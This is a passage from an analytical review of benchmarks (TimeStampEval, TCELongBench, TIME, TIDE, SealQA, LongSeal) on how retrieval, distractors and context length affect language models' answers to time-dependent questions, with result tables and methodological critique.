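Differences in the distractors may explain why the models in Cao's study held up better. Cao's distractors came from ordinary retrieval and were wrong only by accident, while each hard negative targeted a specific question. Even random text has had mixed effects. According to Cao and colleagues, Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding random documents could improve accuracy by as much as 35%, while irrelevant documents that the retriever had ranked highly were harmful.

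### Cutting a transcript down to an extract

The obvious response is to give the model less text. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested this on a task from a podcast about the US Congress, in which the model had to find the exact times in a recording when someone said a given passage of one to ten sentences. The transcript of one House session had 2,772 sentences, each with a start and end time, and came to about 120,000 tokens. In one condition, a string-matching program first picked out the most likely spots, and the model saw only those, about 20 sentences on average in the later tests.

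| Exact times for ten-sentence quotations (%) | Whole transcript | Short extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 52.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 100.0 |

The jump from 22% to 100% is real but rests on few trials. In the first column, Flash-Lite got 8 of 36 tries right, with three tries on each of twelve quotations. The second column comes from only nine tries on three quotations. McCammon's larger test used 60 slightly reworded quotations, each tried three times in each condition. Flash-Lite went from 41.1% to 90.0%, GPT-5 nano from 72.2% to 93.3%, and GPT-5 from 95.6% to 100%. The weak models gained most, mainly because the strong ones had very little room to improve. The extracts also cut the cost of each correct answer by 87% to 96%.

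McCammon concludes that prompt length was the decisive factor, but the design did not isolate length. Besides shortening the prompt, the extracts removed thousands of competing sentences, moved the passage to a new position and left most of the search to the string matcher. The string matcher worked because the quotations were nearly word for word. It would have much less text to match in questions like those in *PAT-Questions*.

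Length alone hurt a decent model less. In a separate run, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning stayed above 95% on verbatim quotations up to 400,000 tokens, then fell to 87% at 500,000 and 84% at 900,000.

The placement of the question made a large difference. With the transcript in its original format, the same model scored 52.2% when the quotation came after the transcript and 83.3% when it came before. Gopher had shown the opposite pattern, but it was given only six sentences at a time. Over 120,000 tokens, seeing the question first presumably helps the model find the relevant parts. FreshPrompt puts the question both before and after the search results, which looks like a sensible precaution.

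### What carries over to questions about time

Few of Cao's factual questions depend on a date, judging by the estimates for Natural Questions. The passages for the Wikipedia questions also came from a single snapshot, which mostly holds one version of each fact, while a web search often returns several versions that were each true at some time. On time-dependent questions, extra passages are therefore more like Lee's hard negatives than Cao's accidental distractors, although nobody wrote them to mislead. The high robustness scores probably overstate how robust models are on these questions. Two newer benchmarks, SealQA's long version and TREK, test the effects of document count and position on such questions directly.

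Both measures can be applied to questions about fresh facts, but the no-degradation rate can't fall below 1 minus closed-book accuracy. GPT-4 answered 12% of FreshQA's fast-changing questions correctly from memory, so its rate there would be at least 88% even if search made every one of those answers wrong. A high rate on fresh facts is therefore almost uninformative. Size robustness is more useful because it has no such floor and can detect when a model gives the current answer with five passages but not with fifty.

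The workplace benchmark includes questions about time, such as what a deadline was at 14:00 on a day when it changed more than once. On these 212 questions, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that going from 10 to 50 records raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 32.5% to 56.1%, a bigger gain than on simple look-ups, where it rose from 67.5% to 77.6%. This makes sense because the history of a revised fact is scattered over several records, and a short list will miss some of them. The smallest Qwen model went from 13.2% to 16.0% on the same questions. For a strong model, adding more documents can help with questions about the past, even though some of the documents contradict one another.

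## TCELongBench and TIME: retrieving parts of a news archive or reading all of it

Every model in the workplace benchmark did better with 50 records than with 10. This raises the question of whether a system should skip retrieval and give the model everything, which is possible when the text is bounded, like a single news story or a body of law. A model that reads the whole file can't miss evidence because of a bad search, but the much longer prompt may make it less accurate. Questions about the order of events test this tradeoff well because they require several dated facts at once.

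### How TCELongBench turns news coverage into questions

In *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark TCELongBench from 2,289 news stories about the Middle East, each lasting between five days and a month. The average story has 29 articles over 17 days and totals about 18,600 tokens.

A language model summarised each article, then combined the summaries into one account per day. GPT-3.5 split the daily accounts into single-sentence key points. Because newspapers repeat earlier news, a program dropped any point that closely matched an earlier one, which removed a third of the points. The rest form a dated chain of events for each story, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the questions from these chains.

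- Detail questions ask about one fact, such as how Syria responded when the US recognised the Golan Heights as Israeli territory. The model picks from four options, and one of the wrong ones comes from an article with a different date.
- Order questions give three shuffled events that involve the same person, place or organisation, and ask for their sequence. In one, Syria requests a UN Security Council meeting (28 March 2019), the US prepares to redraw its maps (29 March) and a Lebanese official comments on disputed farmland (31 March).
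- Forecast questions ask about the story's last day, whose articles the model doesn't see.

Three annotators checked 84 questions. They judged that only 78% of the order questions among them described things that had just happened, as the task requires, so some of the events in those questions are background information.

### Three passages against the whole file

The retrieval systems used models with a 4,096-token window and gave them three 512-token passages. Zhang and colleagues tried BM25, an OpenAI retriever that compares meanings, and a hybrid that pooled and re-ranked the results of both. The long-context systems had windows of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and received all the articles with their dates. The table shows results for the hybrid retriever, and the forecast column covers the multiple-choice version.

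| Model and input | Detail (%) | Order (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 16.7 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5, no articles | 56.5 | 16.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5, three passages | 84.0 | 18.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5, all articles | 82.4 | 19.5 | 61.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, three passages | 68.6 | 14.1 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, all articles | 37.3 | 15.3 | 37.9 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, all articles | 79.4 | 19.8 | 60.3 |
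| GPT-4, all articles | 91.9 | 29.6 | 72.0 |
| People (84 questions) | 85.6 | 71.1 | 75.0 |

These models are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the method. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model with a suitable retriever can match one that reads everything. GPT-3.5's results on detail questions support this, since it scored slightly higher with three passages, about a twelfth of the text, than with the whole file. Vicuna did far better with passages, probably because its longer window was added late and worked badly.

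The claim that the two methods perform similarly means little for questions about the order of events. GPT-3.5 scored 18.8% with retrieved passages and 19.5% with whole files, both close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 was the only model clearly above chance, but the researchers ran it only on whole files, so its lead could come from reading everything or from being a better model.

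The comparison has other flaws, which bias it in different directions. The two GPT-3.5 systems were different versions, released in June and November 2023. When a story was too long for the model's context window, the researchers dropped articles but always kept those from the date of the correct answer, which no real system could do. GPT-3.5 got 56.5% of detail questions right with no articles, and the researchers suspect that it had seen some of this news in training.

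### Sorting by date without a language model

Finding three events is much harder than finding one. When a single query combined all three events, the hybrid retriever returned passages from exactly the three right dates for only 1.1% of order questions. Zhang and colleagues then searched for each event separately and kept the earliest of the top three passages for each, reasoning that later articles often repeat old news. This raised the figure to 26.7%.

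The researchers also sorted the events by the dates on the retrieved passages, without a language model, and this beat the language models by a considerable margin. A system that sorted perfectly whenever all three dates were right, and guessed otherwise, would score roughly 0.267 + 0.733 × 0.167, or 39%. GPT-3.5 scored 18.8% with the same passages, although each one carried its date. GPT-4 scored 29.6% when given every article.

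On the order task, the search misses dates, and the models of 2023 made poor use of the dates they had. A few lines of code can sort the dates the search finds, but can't supply the missing ones.

Finding every event by search also gets much harder as the number of events grows. If each search succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finding all n events is pⁿ. A rate of 26.7% for three events corresponds to about 64% for each, and at that rate a system would find all eight of eight events 3% of the time. Real searches aren't independent, but reading the whole file avoids this compounding.

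### TIME: eleven tasks in three levels

*TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reuses some of these stories in a broader benchmark of 38,522 questions, with tasks at three levels.

| Level | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find dates in the text, calculate the time between events, compare two durations or two dates | When is Benjamin Netanyahu due to address the US Congress? |
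| 2 | Work out what a date range, a position in a sequence or a relative time refers to | What did liberal Democrats do first in response to the planned address? |
| 3 | Relate several events by finding what happened at the same time, sorting them, or reasoning from an altered date | Put three reactions to the address in order |

TIME's questions draw on three kinds of text. The first is narratives of about 1,200 tokens each, written from Wikidata facts. The second is conversations of around 20,000 tokens, which the models read in full. The third is news, with questions covering 600 stories from TCELongBench and sorting questions taken directly from that benchmark.

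Wei and colleagues count an average of 871 articles and 527,000 tokens per story, compared with 29 articles in the original benchmark, and it isn't clear why the number grew so much. They judged it impractical for models to read every article, so they gave each model the top three passages, about 1,500 tokens in all. The news results therefore compare retrievers with one another and don't directly test reading the whole archive.

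### When the model matters and when the passages do

Each model answered the news questions three times, once each with passages from BM25, a retriever that compares meanings, and a hybrid of the two. The scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and word overlap with the correct answer for the other two.

| Task | Retriever | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort three events | Keyword | 3.1 | 26.1 | 27.5 |
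| | Meaning | 1.9 | 23.7 | 24.2 |
| | Hybrid | 2.6 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Question with an explicit date | Keyword | 81.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| | Meaning | 81.3 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| | Hybrid | 82.5 | 84.7 | 86.3 |
| Say when an event happened | Keyword | 48.0 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| | Meaning | 51.0 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| | Hybrid | 51.8 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| Calculate the time between events | Keyword | 27.1 | 70.8 | 79.5 |
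| | Meaning | 32.1 | 76.3 | 84.5 |
| | Hybrid | 34.5 | 79.8 | 86.6 |

The jump in sorting from Llama's 2 or 3% to Qwen's 24 to 27% is probably not a large effect of model size. Guessing would score 16.7%, so ordering events badly doesn't explain a score of 2%. Only answers in the exact form "A,B,C" counted, and Llama most likely added other text. If Llama had merely guessed in the right format, the gap between it and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen could shrink by roughly 14 of its 24 points. The two models also come from different families.

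The two Qwen models make a cleaner comparison. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters changed the sorting score by only −0.7 to +1.4 points. A bigger model can't order events whose dates aren't in its prompt, and the TCELongBench results suggest that three passages seldom cover all three events. The same increase in size raised the score for calculating durations by 7 to 9 points, because that task also requires arithmetic on the dates, and size helps with that.

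On questions with explicit dates, all three models scored between 81% and 86%. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the retriever matters more than the model, but the scores may also be close because the questions are easy. One question is what the controversy over Netanyahu's planned address to Congress was about, and a model could choose the right option from the topic alone, without using the date. The main results don't include a run without passages, so it's hard to say how much the passages contributed. Switching retrievers changed these scores by less than two points.

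The choice of retriever mattered most for calculating durations, where the hybrid beat the keyword search by 7 to 9 points for each of the three models. Wei and colleagues instead stress that GPT-4o scored 10 points lower on sorting with the hybrid retriever than with either of the others. But GPT-4o answered only 29 sorting questions, getting four right with the hybrid and seven with each of the others, so the gap could easily be luck.

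The larger commercial models didn't outperform the Qwen models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 24 to 28% on sorting, the same range as Qwen. GPT-4o scored at most 20% on calculating durations, far below Qwen's 80%, but this probably understates its ability. The prompt for those questions gave dates as examples of the answer format, while the correct answers were durations such as "8 days", so a model that followed the instructions closely may have lost marks.

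### What longer reasoning changed

Wei and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many points the reasoning version gained or lost. The news results use the hybrid retriever.

| Task | Wikidata narratives | Conversations | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say when an event happened | −8.2 | −12.5 | −4.9 |
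| Say which of two events came first | +10.2 | +24.4 | +6.2 |
| Say which of two periods was longer | +17.7 | +11.3 | −4.2 |
| Sort all the events | +11.9 | +0.2 | −5.5 |

Longer reasoning helped with comparing two events in every kind of text but hurt with finding a single date. Wei and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model works through the text systematically, but can get stuck in a loop after picking the wrong date instead of correcting itself. The loss may be specific to this model, because at 32 billion parameters the reasoning version was 2.2 points better at finding dates in conversations and 22.7 points better at comparing two events.

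The gains were smallest on news, where the model saw only three passages and two scores fell. It seems plausible that extra reasoning helps when the dates are in the prompt but can't make up for missing dates. The two versions differ in all of their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

In 2025, even models that had all the text failed most questions that asked them to sort eight events from a narrative or conversation. The best scores, from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were 33% on the narratives, which are only about two pages long, and 10% on the conversations, with 30 questions on each.

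### A 2026 comparison on customs law

Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, ran much the test that TIME could not, with newer models. Their benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Later orders amend earlier ones, so a duty rate or baggage limit has a different correct value at different dates. Nine models answered from memory, with the ten best-matching clauses, and with the full text of the documents from which the question was written. These are GPT-5.2's scores, leaving out partial credit:

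| GPT-5.2 | Memory (%) | Ten clauses (%) | Full documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value set by one document | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Spot whether one fact in a statement is wrong | 58.6 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| Find the value in force when several documents apply | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Find what changed some time after a given date | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 |
| Sort events with their dates removed | 25.7 | 31.4 | 66.2 |
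| Average of all eight tasks | 35.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 |

Retrieval did as well as the full documents or better when one clause held the answer. All nine models judged statements better when given ten retrieved clauses than when given the full documents, and six of the nine were better at finding a single value. Every model was better at sorting with the full documents, by 13 to 37 points. In one sorting question, the model must put four changes to the baggage rules in order, from a 65-kilogram allowance in 2011 to a cut to 36 kilograms in 2025, and no single clause gives the whole history.

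TCELongBench found that retrieval and reading the whole archive scored about the same on questions about the order of events, but only because GPT-3.5 could hardly order events with either method. With models that can order events, retrieval does much worse because it misses some of the evidence.

The gap is this large partly because the search was weak. The program put all the shuffled events into one query and the retriever ignored dates, so Sobhani and colleagues call their retrieval scores a lower bound. A similar single query found all three dates for 1.1% of TCELongBench's order questions. Searching separately for each event would be an easy improvement to try.

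The full-document condition gave each model only the documents known to contain the evidence, so no model read the whole archive either. This is closer to a perfect search than to reading all 644 documents. It shows how much complete evidence helps, but a model that read everything would also have to ignore hundreds of similar orders.

Even with complete evidence, GPT-5.2 was wrong on about a third of sorting questions and two fifths of questions about a later date. Some of these questions require date arithmetic before the look-up can start. The models also had to handle text that mixes Bangla and English and usually gives each date in two calendars, so part of the difficulty is specific to this archive.

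*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports an even larger gap when a model has to combine facts. A keyword search over a collection of updates found nearly all the right ones, but on questions that link two facts, the model scored at least 64 points lower than when it read the full current text. The loss came after retrieval. A model that finds every update still has to work out what the text now says, whereas the full current text already includes the changes. The size of the gap may also depend on how well the model reasons.

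### Paying for the whole file

Reading everything means processing more text for every question. An average TCELongBench story holds about 12 times as much text as its three retrieved passages, and an average TIME news file about 350 times as much. A million-token window would now hold the average TIME file but not the largest, which has 1.2 million tokens. Accuracy can also fall at such lengths, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Congress transcripts.

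*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) similarly reports that, in earlier comparisons, long prompts were generally more accurate but cost substantially more, which has led developers to build systems that route each question by difficulty. For dated material, the number of facts a question needs looks like a good basis for routing. A search engine can handle a question about one duty rate with little or no loss of accuracy, while a question about how the rate changed over ten years justifies reading the whole file, or at least running a separate search for each change.

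## SealQA and LongSeal: search results that conflict or mislead

News archives and customs orders are mostly reliable for their dates, so the main risk in searching them is missing a document. A web search can also return pages that are wrong, outdated or about something else with a similar name. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 254 questions for which Google tends to return such pages, and compares models' answers with and without search. Pasting search results into the prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 22.4% to 11.0%, while ChatGPT's own search tool raised GPT-5's from 37.8% to 63.8%. A second test, LongSeal, puts one useful page among as many as 30 unhelpful ones.

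### Questions written to defeat a search

Six NLP researchers worked on the SealQA questions for eight months, and each question took more than an hour on average. One asks which company was the latest to pass $1 trillion in market value for the first time. When they wrote it, the answer was Broadcom, which passed that mark on 13 December 2024. A model that relies on matching words may pick Berkshire Hathaway, which reached it that August as the first US company outside technology. Pages about either company look relevant, so the model can find the right answer only by comparing the dates.

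The SealQA team included Tu Vu, who led the work on FreshQA. SealQA keeps FreshQA's labels for how fast an answer changes and adds labels for the year each answer last changed, the skills a question needs and what a plain Google search was likely to return.

| Label | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Speed of change | never 79, slow 111, fast 64 |
| Last change in the answer | before 2024 149, in 2024 49, in 2025 56 |
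| Expected search results | conflicting (right and misleading answers mixed) 144, unhelpful (no right answer) 110 |
| Skills needed (a question can need several) | multi-step reasoning, counting or reading charts 184, telling similar things apart 148, temporal tracking 35, reading other languages 14, spotting a false premise 11 |

Temporal tracking means telling apart versions of the same thing over time.

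Seal-0, the core of SealQA, has 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both and Llama 4 Scout failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search, so those five models score zero on it by design. The full set of 254, called Seal-Hard, adds hard questions that were answered correctly in at least one attempt. The scores below are for Seal-Hard unless stated otherwise. Because the questions were selected for model failures, SealQA tests searches that go badly and doesn't measure how often search hurts on ordinary questions.

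GPT-4o mini marked the answers, checking only whether the main answer was right, as in FreshQA's relaxed marking. It agreed with human markers on 98 of 100 answers.

### Pasted search results helped the models that knew least

For most models without a built-in search tool, the team used FreshPrompt, which pastes dated Google snippets into the prompt. The table shows eight models tested this way, ordered by closed-book accuracy.

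| Model | Memory only (%) | Pasted results (%) | Search gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 | −11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 19.3 | 15.4 | −3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 | −0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.6 | 16.9 | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | 7.5 | 10.6 | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.3 | 11.4 | +7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 | 6.3 | +2.0 |

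Two of the closed-book scores here are higher than those in the paper's main table, which lists 0.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's breakdowns add up to the higher scores. The lower ones match the two models' scores on the core questions, so someone probably copied them from the wrong column. OpenAI's o3-mini is missing here because the main table shows a gain of 1.6 points from search, while the breakdowns imply a loss of about one point.

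The three models that already knew the most lost accuracy, and the other five gained or stayed level. GPT-3.5 also lost accuracy on the multi-hop questions in *PAT-Questions*. In both cases the text pasted into the prompt was often bad, so models that already knew more had more correct answers to lose.

Pham and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning models can be highly vulnerable to noisy search results. That is true of DeepSeek-R1, but two other reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3, gained six or seven points. How much a model knew beforehand seems to explain the losses better than whether it reasons at length.

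The same method raised GPT-4's score on FreshQA by 31.4 points under relaxed marking, but it did not improve the newer GPT-4.1's score on SealQA.

### The correct answers that DeepSeek-R1 lost

DeepSeek-R1's losses were concentrated on facts that didn't need a search. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on never-changing questions and from 24.3% to 9.9% on slow-changing ones. On fast-changing questions, where memory is least useful, it rose only from 6.2% to 7.8%, which is a single extra question. The percentages convert into these numbers of correct answers, from memory and then with search:

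| Model and kind of search | Never (of 79) | Slow (of 111) | Fast (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, pasted results | 26 → 12 | 27 → 11 | 4 → 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, pasted results | 8 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, built-in search | 16 → 10 | 17 → 12 | 2 → 8 |
| GPT-4.1, built-in search | 17 → 14 | 20 → 27 | 1 → 11 |
| GPT-5 mini, built-in search | 22 → 44 | 18 → 70 | 3 → 39 |
| GPT-5, built-in search | 38 → 51 | 47 → 77 | 11 → 34 |

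Search displaced about 30 of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers and added almost no new knowledge. On questions whose answers last changed before 2024, the model's correct answers fell from 53 to 22, while on those that changed in 2025 they rose from none to 3. These are net changes, so the model could have lost more correct answers than the figures show.

Llama 4 Scout's score stayed at 5.9% because a smaller version of the same exchange evened out. The model lost three correct answers on never-changing questions and gained about three on fast-changing ones. GPT-4.1 mini gained six on fast-changing questions but lost eleven on the rest, so its total fell from 13.8% to 11.8% even with built-in search.

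SealQA allows a rough estimate of two terms in the search gain formula, accuracy without evidence (b) and closed-book accuracy (c), because it includes 110 questions for which the researchers expected Google to return no right answer. On those questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.9% from memory (c) and 9.1% with pasted search results (b). The two scores would have been about equal if the model had ignored the useless snippets.

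It's less clear what the model did instead. Pham and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout declined to answer more often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did, so some of the lost answers may have been refusals. A refusal is less harmful than a confident wrong answer, but neither earns credit.

The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 had the same kind of trade-off, but a more favorable one. It lost 14 correct answers on never- and slow-changing questions and gained 4 on fast-changing ones. The pasted-results method was the same for both versions, so the size of the original model's loss was partly due to the model itself.

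### Pasted results and built-in search on the same questions

OpenAI's chat models and GPT-5 used the search tool built into ChatGPT, which lets a model write its own queries.

| Built-in search | Memory only (%) | With search (%) | Search gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1 | 13.4 | +4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.8 | 15.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | +5.5 |
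| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 16.9 | 60.2 | +43.3 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 37.8 | 63.8 | +26.0 |

GPT-5 gained 26 points with built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 with a different form of search. The difference can't be credited to built-in search alone, because the models differ too. GPT-5 is newer and stronger, and the GPT-4 models with the same kind of tool gained little or did worse.

GPT-4.1 is the best case for separating the two because the team ran it in four ways. It got 38 questions right from memory, 37 with FreshPrompt, 49 with Self-Ask and 52 with built-in search. Pham and colleagues took the gap between FreshPrompt and built-in search as a sign that training a model to search works better than pasting results into its prompt. But Self-Ask also works through prompting, and it came within three questions of the built-in tool. Self-Ask differs from FreshPrompt mainly in searching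 for several simpler questions, so better queries seem to account for most of GPT-4.1's improvement.

Splitting the question also reduced the harm from search for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 18.9% with Self-Ask against 11.0% with FreshPrompt, though it still did worse than when answering from memory. This makes sense because the questions were written so that Google would return bad results for the full question, and a simpler sub-question may avoid those results.

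The two methods ranked in the opposite order on FreshQA. A single query is enough when the first page of results has the answer, and SealQA excludes most such questions.

GPT-5's scores may be inflated, because the team tested it after publishing the questions and answers and couldn't stop a model with web access from finding them. It's hard to say by how much. GPT-5 with search scored 43.2% on the core, which implies about 80% on the other 143 questions. A model that had simply looked up the answers would presumably have done better on the core.

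Search again narrowed the gap between a larger and a smaller model, with GPT-5 mini trailing GPT-5 by 20.9 points without search and 3.6 with it. Newer models have scored higher. LLM Stats' *Seal-0*, a page that collects published scores, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 57.4% on the core set and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with only 27 billion parameters, at 47.2%. However, developers now use the benchmark too. Pham and colleagues list Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi among its users on their conference poster, and scores on a public test of 111 questions become less informative as more teams work with it.

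### Unhelpful pages, conflicting pages and questions about time

Pham and colleagues report that unhelpful search results, none of which contains the right answer, hurt performance more than conflicting ones. The evidence for this is fairly thin.

| Accuracy (%) | Unhelpful, memory | Unhelpful, search | Conflicting, memory | Conflicting, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, pasted results | 20.9 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 12.5 |
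| gpt-oss-120b, pasted results | 6.4 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4.1, built-in search | 14.5 | 18.2 | 15.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5, built-in search | 36.4 | 62.7 | 38.9 | 64.6 |

Every model in the table scored lower on the unhelpful group both with search and from memory, so the lower scores with search are partly due to harder questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much on the unhelpful group (11.8 points) as on the conflicting one (11.1).

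The difference was clearest for gpt-oss-120b, which gained 15 questions where the right answer appeared somewhere in the results and one where it didn't. A model can use a mixed set of pages if they contain the evidence and it can tell which page to trust.

GPT-5 gained about 26 points on both groups, including the questions labeled "unhelpful" because Google supposedly returns nothing useful for them. The label describes the results of searching for the question as written. GPT-5 could reword the query or search again, so the label is much less informative for agentic search than for pasted search results.

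The 35 temporal-tracking questions are too few to support strong conclusions, since each is worth 2.9 points. With search, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8 correct answers to 5, GPT-4.1 stayed at 9 and Llama 4 Scout rose from 2 to 3. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each got 20 right with search (57.1%), below GPT-5's 64.7% on the reasoning questions. Models did worst on the questions with false premises or sources in other languages, but those groups have only 11 and 14 questions.

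Grouping questions by the year their answers last changed gives larger groups and a steadier pattern. OpenAI's o3, which always had its search tool, scored 45.9% on answers from before 2024 and 14.5% on those from 2025. GPT-4.1 with search scored 25.5% and 7.1%. GPT-5 with search scored 67.1% and 58.0%, a much smaller gap, so the stronger model also handled recent facts far better.

Some of the answers changed during the study. Judging from the early scores, 56 questions had answers that had last changed in 2025. Judging from the later ones, including GPT-5's, 69 did. Updating the answers keeps a benchmark like this valid, but the models weren't all given quite the same test.

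### Half wrong with the right page in hand

Misleading results explain only part of the low scores. The team also gave four models the evidence for each question without distractors.

| Accuracy (%) | Memory only | With search | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini | 14.6 | 12.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (figures match the May 2025 update) | 19.3 | 15.4 | 49.2 |
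| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9 | 5.9 | 33.5 |

The last column is an estimate of a, accuracy with the evidence present, under ideal conditions. Perfect retrieval would have tripled GPT-4.1's closed-book score, but the model would still have got more than half of the questions wrong. The evidence often implies an answer without stating it, so the model has to count items, read a chart or rule out a near match.

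The questions were hard for people too. Five NLP researchers who hadn't written any of them answered a sample of 50, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. On the same sample, o3 scored 28.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 6.0%. The researchers then saw five pages for each question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, and their average rose only to 50.4%.

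Informed people get half the answers wrong even with the right page in front of them, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the wording. One question is which two countries share the longest continuous border. The accepted answer is Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-5 answered Canada and the United States and included the Alaskan stretch in its total, which "continuous" presumably rules out. It also didn't search, on the grounds that the fact was stable. Skipping the search for stable facts is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves a model without a check when it has learned a fact wrongly or misread the question.

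### More reasoning effort made little difference

OpenAI's reasoning models let users choose how much text the model generates while working on a problem. On the 111 core questions, raising this setting had no consistent effect:

| Correct answers on the core | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, pasted results | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini, built-in search | 7 | 6 | 5 |
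| o3, built-in search | 13 | 19 | 16 |

GPT-5's best score was 43.2%, which it reached at high effort. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning over noisy results can amplify irrelevant or misleading details. *Lost in the Noise* found something similar when it added distractors to prompts, and one of SealQA's sample responses seems to show the same problem. The question asks how many times a US team has won the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, since 1997. While reasoning, o3 came across MIT's win in 2022 and correctly suspected that the answer was one, but its final answer was zero.

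However, the numbers are too small to establish that extra reasoning hurts. Over five runs at medium effort, o4-mini answered 18 of the core questions correctly at least once, compared with 6 in a single run. For o3-mini, the figures were about 10 and 3. A model this inconsistent between runs will easily produce differences of two or three questions between settings. The safer conclusion is that more reasoning didn't compensate for poor search results.

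### LongSeal: one useful page among 12, 20 or 30 distractors

LongSeal uses the same 254 questions but removes the search. Each prompt contains distractors and one gold document, taken from the pages the question writers cited. The evidence is always present, so r is 1 and any loss comes from how the model handles the prompt.

The distractors are real web pages. For each question, the team took Google's top ten pages, another ten limited to pre-2023 content, and more pages from three related queries that GPT-4o mini wrote. It dropped duplicates and pages longer than 10,000 tokens, then used GPT-4o mini to remove pages from which a reader could infer the right answer. This left over 7,600 documents, about 30 per question, so some questions may not have had a full 30 distractors. The paper on TREK, a newer benchmark, also objects that nearly all the distractors are older than the gold document.

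The prompts averaged 27,600 tokens with 12 distractors, 54,500 with 20 and 70,100 with 30. The scores below are for prompts with the gold document right after the question. Memory-only scores come from the same questions in SealQA.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Memory only (%) | 12 distractors (%) | 20 distractors (%) | 30 distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 13.8 | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
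| GPT-4o mini | 128,000 | 9.1 | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 128,000 | not tested | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o mini scored 14.9 points above its closed-book accuracy with 12 distractors, 2.8 points below it with 20, and 5.2 points below it with 30. The right page was in the prompt every time, and in this test it came first. No improvement in search could fix the losses at 20 and 30 distractors, because accuracy with the right page in the prompt (a) had fallen below closed-book accuracy (c).

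The size of GPT-4o mini's context window doesn't explain the collapse. With 20 distractors, 99.2% of the prompts fit in its 128,000-token window, so truncation could account for about two of the 254 questions. The average prompt filled less than half of the window, so the model failed to handle long prompts well before they reached the limit.

GPT-4.1 mini barely declined, and it has a window eight times larger. This doesn't show that the larger window helped, because the two models differ in many other ways, including how their developer trained them to use long text. Llama 4 Scout, the fourth model, also accepts a million tokens, but it lost accuracy as distractors were added, although Pham and colleagues show its scores only on a chart. A large window is still a hint that the developer meant the model for long prompts.

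We can't tell from this experiment whether prompt length or misleading content lowered accuracy. Going from 12 to 20 distractors nearly doubled the average prompt length, and Du and colleagues found that length alone can lower accuracy. But the added pages also closely resembled the gold document. GPT-4o mini lost three quarters of its accuracy from 12 to 20 distractors and much less from 20 to 30, when the prompt grew by 15,600 tokens.

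Position mattered less than the number of distractors. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy stayed about the same wherever the gold document was, even with 30 distractors, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better when the document came later. Neither showed the mid-prompt dip in accuracy reported in *Lost in the Middle*. GPT-4.1 mini knew only 13.8% of the answers from memory, so memory probably didn't hide an effect of position. It missed the answer about 70% of the time wherever the document was.

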